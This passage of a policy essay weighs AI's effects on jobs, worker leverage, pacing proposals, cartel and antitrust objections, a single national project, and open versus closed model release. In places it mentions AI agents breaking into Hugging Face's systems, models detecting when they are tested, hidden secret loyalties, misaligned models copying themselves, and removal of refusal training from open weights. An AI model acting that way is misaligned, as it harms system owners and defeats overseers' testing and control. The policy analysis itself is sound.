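A researcher will find an 87% fall in new hires but no layoffs. Total staff will fall only from 600 to 584, a drop of less than 3% that is easy to mistake for noise. If all twenty-six missing graduates take jobs in shops and cafés, unemployment won't change, although their pay will.

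The French numbers fit this pattern well. Young people in the most exposed occupations were hired less often but also left their jobs less often, with endings of permanent contracts down 23%. The hiring studies and the reassuring unemployment rate measure different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between them.

The 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found also depends on the comparison group. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it would have been much smaller if young people had also done badly in those jobs, as they did in Canada. The Canadian and American samples also differ, because Statistics Canada's youngest group includes fifteen-year-olds, many of whom work after school, while the American sample covers only full-time employees.

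Even in Canada, the evidence of disruption depends on which workers are studied. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had growing difficulty finding work compared with those in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups have lost or left jobs at about the same rate. If more people are applying, each applicant's chances can get worse even when employers hire at the same rate as before.

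Surveys of employers also seem to contradict each other. The Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area firms which use AI more intensively tend to expect faster job growth, at least in manufacturing and services. But Genre and Parpais reported for the same bank that some 7,000 French firms surveyed expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on jobs over three years. A firm that wins customers with AI may hire more people while its rivals lose customers and shrink, so the heaviest users could be growing even if AI reduces employment overall.

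The Canadian hiring rates are evidence against a large effect of AI in Canada so far, and differences in method don't fully account for them. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also suggests that AI is a secondary cause of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. According to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* (2026), the study attributed 2.9 percentage points of the rise between April 2023 and late 2025 to a shortage of openings, and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills.

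AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it hasn't caused mass unemployment. Drago and Laine predicted something like this in April 2025. They expected companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then lay people off from the bottom up as AI improved. The data fit the first stage of that prediction, but they also fit a weak job market that recovers in two years.

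This counts as modest harm in the welfare argument, but it matters more for the leverage argument, because graduates who can't find work have no employer to bargain with and no union to join.

### Restoring pay without restoring leverage

Suppose AI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200, while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 25%. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, leaving workers worse off even though the country is twice as rich. The income of people who own capital, such as shares, buildings and machines, rises from 40 to 150.

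A levy of only 6.7% on the 150 of capital income would raise the 10 needed to make up their lost pay.

| | Before AI | After AI | After the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 150 | 140 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 25% | 30% |

The owners would still have three and a half times what they started with. If welfare were the only concern, this would nearly solve the problem, at least on average. Some workers would still lose a lot while others gained, so the money would have to reach the right people.

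AI could reduce workers' leverage over owners. Suppose that before AI, a general strike would have cut output from 100 to 10. Owners, who received 40 of the original 100, would have lost at least 30, so they had good reason to negotiate. Suppose that after AI, output is 200, workers are paid 50, and a strike would remove only 50 of output. Owners would keep the remaining 150 and pay no wages, leaving them as well off as before the strike, so they could let it run for a year.

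The government also comes to rely less on workers for revenue. If it taxes wages and profits at the same rate, workers provide 60% of its revenue before AI and 25% afterwards. The levy adds to the revenue from owners, so the government depends on owners to pay for the workers' cheques. If it cut those cheques, the workers could protest and vote, but they couldn't stop production.

A larger levy doesn't solve this either. Workers would need a transfer of 70 to get back to 60% of output, which requires a levy of about 47%. They would be rich, with incomes of 120, but a strike would still cost the owners nothing before tax.

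### The main remedies

Semafor reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for protecting workers against job losses from AI and proposed policies that would move money from firms to workers. He warned that AI could bring both huge growth and massive unemployment. Anthropic is among the firms likely to pay, which counts in the proposal's favour. A government can also start transfers quickly, in its next budget, and increase them if unemployment rises.

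Deciding who would get the money is harder. Wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone moves to a worse-paid job, could help an experienced accountant. But a scheme that bases payments on previous earnings would give little or nothing to a graduate who never got a first job. The evidence so far is mostly about people like her, so a bill should cover first-time job-seekers too.

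Drago and Laine doubt that large transfers will happen. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large reductions came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from peaceful political choice. They also think governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens. If American AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila, a US levy would probably not help them. Still, the levy in the example is only 6.7%, and governments have passed much larger taxes without a revolution.

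Public ownership, as in Senator Sanders' plan for a wealth fund paid for by a tax on AI firms, might last longer than transfers. In the example, a fund that owned 6.7% of the country's capital would collect the same 10 as the levy. If profits doubled again, the fund's income would double without a new vote, and selling off a fund is usually harder than cutting a payment. Critics can reasonably reply that investors won't believe a "one-time" 50% tax will happen only once, so they will invest elsewhere.

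Shares also come with votes, which could restore some leverage, but the fund's managers would cast those votes on citizens' behalf. A president who appointed the managers could gain a great deal of power over AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could own capital and remain wealthy but still lose their role in economic decisions.

Retraining is more popular than either and may be the weakest of the main remedies, depending on what it teaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentors. A six-month classroom course in bookkeeping would therefore teach people what AI does best. Subsidised apprenticeships make more sense, because they provide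 the experience that firms stop offering when they stop hiring juniors.

People could also retrain for work that requires their physical presence. In France, overall hiring of people aged 21 to 29 in such jobs rose by about 1%, while it fell by 22.1% in exposed jobs. Retraining could work well for a few thousand accountants who become nurses, but Carvalho objects that it may not work for everyone. Earlier machines moved people from manual work into work that needed more thought, and he thinks there may be no higher level of work left for people to move into once AI can do the thinking.

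His own priority is competition policy. Regulators usually ask whether a merger will raise prices for consumers, and he wants them to ask how much economic control a company is accumulating. He also suggests choosing some legislators at random from the population, which would give ordinary people a place in government that doesn't depend on their work or money. These measures address leverage directly, but they wouldn't help someone who can't pay rent this month.

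Drago and Laine favour technology that makes people more useful and AI that answers to individual users, because they think better institutions won't be stable on their own if people stop mattering economically. But their own account of companies weakens this proposal. They expect AI to eventually do better without people in the loop, and rivals to crush any firm that keeps employees for sentimental reasons. A tool that helps an accountant would then protect her job only until another tool could do it without her.

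### Is job loss slower and easier to reverse?

A government can raise benefits next year if it set them too low this year, but it can't undo an extinction. For welfare policy, this is a convincing reason to rank economic disruption behind the other two risks. But unemployment can also do lasting harm. Someone who spends her twenties in bad jobs may earn less for decades, and later payments can't give her back those years.

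The leverage argument is harder to dismiss in this way, because even a government that could correct a bad labour policy needs a reason to do so. If the legislator waits fifteen years, passing the levy will require the votes of colleagues whose budgets, and perhaps campaigns, depend on the companies that would pay it.

A legislator who watches wages might not get a clear warning until it is nearly too late. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first as AI spreads and then collapse before AI can do everything. Other assumptions produce milder results, but the model is a reason not to treat rising pay as proof that workers are safe.

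Pensioners are a better reason for optimism. They can't strike, and few employers need them, yet governments in rich democracies compete hard for their votes. People can lose leverage at work without losing political power, as long as elections stay free and the winners take office. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's work, so nobody has tested what happens when a government needs hardly anyone. That is true, but the most frightening version of the leverage argument then requires something like the minister with forty thousand obedient agents. A law dividing command over those agents might protect unemployed citizens better than a law about jobs.

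### Won't there be new jobs?

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive, which increases demand for them. In past technological revolutions, new jobs made up for the ones that disappeared. Between 1700 and 1840, the share of British men who worked in agriculture fell from 61.2% to 28.6%, while industry's share rose from 18.5% to 47.3%.

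Defenders of the leverage argument can fairly reply that AI may differ from earlier technology. The power loom couldn't do the new jobs that cheap cloth created, so people did them. An AI that matched humans at nearly all cognitive work could do the new jobs too. People might still find work, since it can make sense to hire a slower worker when the faster one is busy elsewhere. But if software did an hour of the accountant's work for ten cents, no employer would pay her much more than that, which is too little to live on.

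Another reply about history comes from Carvalho, who relies on *Power and Progress* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They found that new technology raised wages only under certain conditions, such as when workers could bargain collectively and strike. On this view, earlier automation turned out well partly because workers had leverage, so it can't reassure anyone who fears that workers are about to lose it. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness.

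The evidence still favours the people who expect new work to appear. Unemployment is low, and jobs where AI mostly helps people are holding up. AI would have to become much more general, and much cheaper than people across most of the economy, before the precedents stopped applying. That could happen quickly, but the hiring figures don't show that it has begun.

The case for putting economic disruption first is strongest when "first" means the most money, which the legislator can vote for in a budget without using her only AI bill. She has less reason to use that bill on it, because the payments can start later and the leverage argument mostly supports laws on competition, ownership and political power. If she chooses a labour bill, it should include something workers could still defend in ten years, such as a right to negotiate over how their employer uses AI. That right will be easier to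 win while their employer still needs them.

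## When safety measures concentrate power

A law that makes AI safer can also make it easier for someone to seize control of it. People who worry about misalignment often want few developers, since a regulator can watch three companies more closely than thirty. They also often want a regulator strong enough to stop a training run, and rivals who coordinate so that none of them neglects safety to get ahead. But with so few companies, whoever runs one may have AI that almost nobody else has. A president could turn the regulator against his opponents, and rivals who coordinate on safety can also coordinate to keep competitors out.

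Dispersing control can increase the risk of accidents. Suppose every developer of powerful AI has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. The yearly chance of at least one serious accident is then 2% with one developer and about 18% with ten independent developers. Ten developers may also race each other and take less care as a result. With only one developer, though, no outsider has a system good enough to audit it.

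The conflict is sharpest when the same feature of a measure both improves safety and concentrates power. A licensing office makes accidents less likely because an official can refuse a licence, but that power also lets the official ask for a favour in return for granting one. A rule that makes companies publish their test results gives nobody a comparable power. So it helps to ask whether a proposal gives somebody the power to decide or gives many people information.

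### The pacing debate of 2026

Pacing means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up, without halting development altogether. It became a serious proposal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, some of them senior executives, didn't ask for a slowdown but asked the US government to help build the tools for one in case it is ever needed.

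They wanted the government's help because the companies might all prefer a slower race, but each would fall behind if it slowed alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for the slowdown to begin. He thought an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

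- outside evaluators with the access of an employee, working inside every frontier company
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, agreed among companies in democracies
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments

He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he never explains how he gets from a test with the safeguards switched off to that forecast.

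Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's monopoly on advanced AI. This objection is also about concentrated control, but by a country rather than a company.

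By the end of November Amodei had turned the idea into an outline for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no model could cross without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei's essay proposes no values for them.

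The most novel element is a 60- to 90-day wait before developers may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.

Suppose each model builds its successor in half the time its own construction took, so four generations take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 days in all. If each new model must wait 90 days before building its successor, the same four generations take 495 days. The wait adds proportionally little delay when generations are slow, but far more as they speed up. Older models could keep working during the wait, so the actual delay would be shorter.

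Anthropic's own rule is much weaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's voluntary wait is 14 days, which would stretch the four generations to only 267 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Some critics think the plan is far too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, like Sanders, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it can be enforced, because a company could manipulate its risk reports and the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

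### The charge of a cartel

Other critics think the plan would benefit Anthropic. They accuse the company of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Their argument starts from the fact that the companies asking for rules are ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they "have a duopoly" at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. The six-week delay suggests he was partly right that they didn't need permission. His duopoly claim is weaker, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the two companies had slowed down together, they could have lost the lead.

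The critics also argue that the rules would take a larger share of small companies' revenue. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 10% at one that earns $200 million. Il Foglio calls this raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage for it once the state imposes the same burden on everyone else.

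Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain size. His November plan covers only frontier developers, so the company with $200 million would pay nothing. This answers most of the objection, but the company would start paying once it had grown enough to threaten the leaders, which is when a cartel would most want it to pay. The liability point is also weaker now, because Amodei insists in the November essay that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

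The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slower race would also save the leaders money, because companies losing billions on training could cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. It compares the embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railway cartels once lobbied for, which exposed any member that secretly cut its prices.

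The comparison to a cartel proves less than it seems to, because any agreement to hold back needs a way to catch cheats, whether it is meant to keep prices high or to keep agents from breaking into other people's computers. A better test is what the agreement limits. Limits on selling today's models would look like a cartel. A wait before a new model works on its successor looks more like a safety measure, particularly since it exempts safety research, but it could still raise prices by reducing the number of new models.

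Last, the critics say that the evaluators are not neutral. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative replies that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. His job is also relevant when weighing his view that other issues seem irrelevant if misaligned AI takes over. Anthropic's June policy framework would partly address the critics' concern. The Decoder reports that each company would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

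Even if every premise holds, the danger may still be real. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both gained from a ban on selling alcohol. Amodei may belong to both groups, believing in the danger and also standing to profit from regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but still objects to letting the industry police itself. That seems right, since a legislator can vote for a waiting period without trusting the man who proposed it.

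### What competition law allows

Amodei also asked for a "narrow waiver" from US antitrust law, which bars agreements that restrict competition, so that rivals could hold "certain kinds of safety conversations". People who agree on little else criticized the request. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to big companies writing the rules under the protection of one.

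Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish talking about safety from agreeing to slow down. Officials have said since 2014 that companies may share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Felstead (2026) takes up that harder question in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and sees a real legal risk for the companies. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could fall into that category because it is, in form, an agreement to stop making something.

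He illustrates this with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is fixed. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, and higher if each signs a contract with a common auditor. If the companies sign a pact with one another, a court might condemn it without considering their reasons. A prosecutor would use the same promises, notices and checks that would make a pause effective as evidence of an illegal agreement.

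Citing safety might not protect a company in an antitrust case. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption from Congress but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz proposes a sensible limit in its submission to the agencies (a16z, 2026). It wants legal protection for companies that share evaluations and information about misuse, but thinks any exchange of plans for future innovation should remain "highly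 suspect".

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This also answers Gomez, since a legislature would write the rule in public. The state would then decide the pace of development instead of the companies, which is safer only if the state can be trusted with that decision more than they can.

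### Who can stop a model, and who can use it

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's essay has pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who control the kill switch, Freedom Bunker reports. The complaint is a good one, although the outlet is fiercely partisan.

The power to stop a model is less dangerous than the power to use it. The emergency law that the legislator voted against would have given one official both powers. A regulator who can only block a model can't order it to do anything, but he can still abuse the power, for example by hinting to a company that its next model will pass if it stops selling to the opposition's campaign. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make such abuse harder. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the government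 would have to ask a federal court to block a model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. An honest regulator would also have to wait for the court, and the delay could be harmful if a model is already breaking into other people's systems.

An older objection concerns control over computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide, so advocates of strict control have long seen chips as the natural thing to regulate. But developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic itself expects the amount needed for a dangerous model to fall. A government that wanted to keep every such model out of private hands would have to watch data centres at first, then university clusters, and perhaps eventually people's homes. It would also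 decide who got chips, and a future dictator could inherit the whole system. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, warned in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and could undo much of the freedom won since the Enlightenment.

However, most remedies for concentrated power spread dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. An AI that helps an opposition party anticipate a coup can also help someone else plan one. If an army buys AI from four developers, thieves can try to steal the technology from any of the four. Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities furthest, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

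Wider access can also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to work out how the agents had attacked it, Claude's safeguards blocked its questions, so the company used GLM, an open Chinese model, according to The American Conservative. One case doesn't show that defenders usually win, and the defenders who most need a capable model could get access without everyone else getting it.

### Toner's case for dynamism

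Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, examines this tension in *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI* (2025). She borrows the distinction between stasis and dynamism from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*. People who favour stasis want somebody to steer society towards a chosen outcome or keep it as it is. Dynamists want many people to try things, criticise one another and correct mistakes, under rules general enough to leave the outcome open.

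Toner takes the dangers of very advanced AI seriously, but she objects that many popular remedies, such as restricting the technology to a few trusted developers, are stasist. They rely on a small group to get everything right, and they weaken the competition and criticism that would expose its mistakes. She therefore wants people who work on safety to look for measures that keep a society dynamic, and to count the loss of dynamism against any measure that reduces it.

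Her argument improves on the usual complaint about regulation because it allows for the rules that dynamism needs. If nobody can find out what a company's models did last month, nobody can learn from the mistakes, so the market isn't dynamic in her sense. Her test would allow a law that required companies to publish incidents, but not one that gave three companies a permanent licence.

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. If one failure could be permanent, as those who put alignment first fear, letting ten developers experiment creates ten chances of a mistake nobody can correct. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a conclusion close to Toner's from the opposite expectation, that AI will be a normal technology. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be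 normal. Toner has the harder task, because she wants dynamism to work even if AI becomes superhuman. She acknowledges that she is still looking for a way to do this, and I would not expect anyone to have found one yet.

### One national project or several

The proposal that would concentrate power most is to merge the leading companies' work into a single national project, like the one the United States set up to build the atomic bomb. Hadshar and Davidson examined the idea for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

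A merger would end the race between American companies, which is its main attraction for anyone worried about misalignment. But it could also convince China that the United States was seeking dominance, and so speed up the race between the two countries. The effect on security is also unclear. A government could defend one project better than several companies can defend themselves, but a project that important would attract the best spies in the world.

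The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no domestic rival able to audit it or sell the army a second system, and whoever controlled the project would have exclusive access to its AI, which would make a coup easier. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, mostly for this reason, but stress that they are very uncertain.

Suppose that with several projects, misaligned AI has a 10% chance of destroying all the future's value, and that if alignment holds, there is a 5% chance of a lasting dictatorship. Suppose also that having a single project lowers the misalignment risk to 8% but raises the dictatorship risk to 10%. If a dictatorship would destroy half the future's value, several projects are slightly better, preserving an expected 87.8% of that value compared with 87.4%. If it would destroy only a fifth, a single project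 is better, at 90.2% compared with 89.1%. The differences are small and the inputs are invented, but merging projects is very hard to reverse, which is a reason to keep several while the results are this close.

### Eight measures and three aims

The scores below run from +2 (the measure helps an aim a lot) to −2 (it seriously harms the aim). A zero means the measure has little effect, or that its effects roughly cancel out. These scores are judgements, and designing a measure differently could change most of them by a point.

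| Measure | Preventing misalignment | Preventing concentration of control | Limiting economic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Licensing, with power to block | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Single national project | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Waiting period | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Shared access | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Whistleblower protection | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Audits for secret loyalties | +1 | +2 | 0 |
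| Security of model weights | +1 | 0 | 0 |

**Outside testing** can catch a misaligned model and show people outside the company what the model can do. Its score is limited because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and companies can influence the tests. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold also helps decide when a competitor's model clears it.

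The **single national project** gets a +1 for ending the domestic race, though a weak one because of how China might respond. Its economic score is zero because its profits could go to the public, but it would also give the government income that doesn't depend on workers.

A **waiting period** is the only measure here with three positive scores. It gives people time to study a model before it shapes the next one. It also makes a short lead less valuable, since a company three months ahead can't immediately turn that lead into years of progress. Workers and governments get longer to adjust. These benefits depend on the rule binding every serious competitor. A wait that bound only American companies could give a foreign state the lead. If one official could extend the wait for his enemies but not for his friends, the second score would turn negative.

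**Shared access** does most to prevent a monopoly on powerful AI, and cheaper tools could help small firms compete. Sharing also makes dangerous abilities available to more people. AI Central cites an argument that Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners early access to Mythos, might break antitrust law. Sharing access only with selected partners spreads control much less than sharing it with every qualified defender.

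Whistleblower protection helps against both an unsafe training run and a planned coup, because in each case an insider has to notice the problem and report it. It costs little and gives officials no new powers. It can't help where AI agents have replaced the staff who would have noticed.

**Audits for secret loyalties**, like many alignment audits, look for a goal that a model hides from the people using it. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that auditors would need the training data. The score for misalignment is lower because an audit that looks for loyalty to a person could miss a goal that no person chose.

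**Security of model weights** keeps thieves from running a stolen model without its safeguards and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Much work remains; Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The effects on concentration of control cancel out, because good security stops a foreign state from stealing a model but also helps a company keep its best model to itself, unless auditors have access.

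**Licensing** is the strongest measure against misalignment because it can stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. It scores −1 because an official decides who gets a license, and large companies can best afford to persuade him. A legislator who wants the power to block models could have a court review each refusal, exempt small developers and give the test results to every party in the legislature. These safeguards might raise the score to zero, but they would also slow the licensing office, and she would have to decide how many weeks of delay they are worth.

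## Open or closed release of powerful models

A licensing office can stop a model only while its developer holds the only copies, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But publishing them is also the most thorough way to keep a few companies from having powerful AI to themselves. The choice between open and closed release is therefore one of the most direct trade-offs in AI policy between concentration of control and other dangers.

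### What a developer can release

A developer can publish a model's weights, the code that trains and runs it, or the data it learned from. Or it can keep all of these private and sell access, with customers sending requests to machines the developer controls. The weights matter most because they are enough to run the model and change it.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers publish the data and code as well as the weights. Few developers do. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases, and that none came with the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An auditor who downloads only the weights will therefore lack the training data, which may be the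 best evidence that a model has a secret loyalty.

Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, following Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which has six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything |
| Staged release | Weaker versions first, or access for a few people | Stop before the next stage |
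| Hosted access | A website or app | Monitor use, ban users, change or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface | A connection to their own software | The same |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and modify | Publish a new version |
| Fully open | Weights, code and data | Publish a new version |

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Suppose a developer learns that its model will help people plan a poisoning if they ask in Welsh. If the model is closed, engineers can block such questions the same day, search the logs for anyone who asked and ban them. A developer that has made the weights public can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

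*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access. Once a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are released, the main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. But the tendency to refuse is also stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can change it with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

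Open models often have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 may also resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, better than other Chinese open models, so developers have some choice about how much care to take. Stronger safeguards would deter a curious teenager, but not a criminal with a few thousand dollars to spend on removing them.

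### How each concern judges release

People worried about concentrated control see an advantage in the fact that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, because a company that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a newspaper. Publishing weights also makes it harder for anyone to keep exclusive access to a model, which is one of the routes to a coup.

Open release is a much better safeguard against a chief executive who wants power than against a minister who does. If the interior minister with forty thousand obedient agents used a closed model, it might refuse to pick out opposition donors for punishment, or its developer might cancel the contract. With open weights, she could train the refusals away, and no supplier could stop her.

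People worried about misalignment have reasons both to support and to oppose open release. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. But a developer can't switch off a misaligned model that thousands of people have downloaded. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi writes that after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman told reporters the model responsible had been shut down permanently. He adds that open-weight models "very obviously, cannot have a kill switch". If OpenAI had published that model's weights, it could have shut down only its own copies.

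Of the three concerns, economic disruption gives the least clear answer on whether to release powerful models openly. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Low prices help a small accounting firm compete with a large one, but they also make it cheaper for both to stop hiring graduates. If free models push down AI developers' profits, a levy on those profits will raise less for people who lose work, so a government would have to tax the companies that use AI instead.

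### When open models stay in few hands

People can download a model without being able to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips, and concedes that most people who have the model can't run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

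In practice, most users rent the computing power. "No one is running these models on their devices," Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, says in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. A government that controlled the large data centres could therefore stop most of its citizens from using Kimi K3, even if they all had the file.

Renting an open model still gives customers more freedom than renting a closed one. If one data centre refuses to serve an opposition party, the party can take the same weights to another. Models that fit on consumer hardware also catch up with the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That delay is short for most purposes, but it would be too long if automated research had made a lead of a few months decisive.

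Users of an open model also depend on someone to train the next one, and training a model takes far more money and computing power than running it. Meta's Ravid Shwartz Ziv says that at big companies the decision to publish usually comes from a few researchers and "can change next week".

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the extra risk created by releasing a model, compared with what people could already do without it. Showing that an open model could help a criminal isn't enough to establish marginal risk, because almost any tool can.

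The idea gained influence in a dispute about models much weaker than today's. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argued that some models would soon be too risky to publish, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, called for better evidence. It proposed a six-step test and found that most studies of the dangers had skipped some of the steps. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reasoned similarly that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but it advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act.

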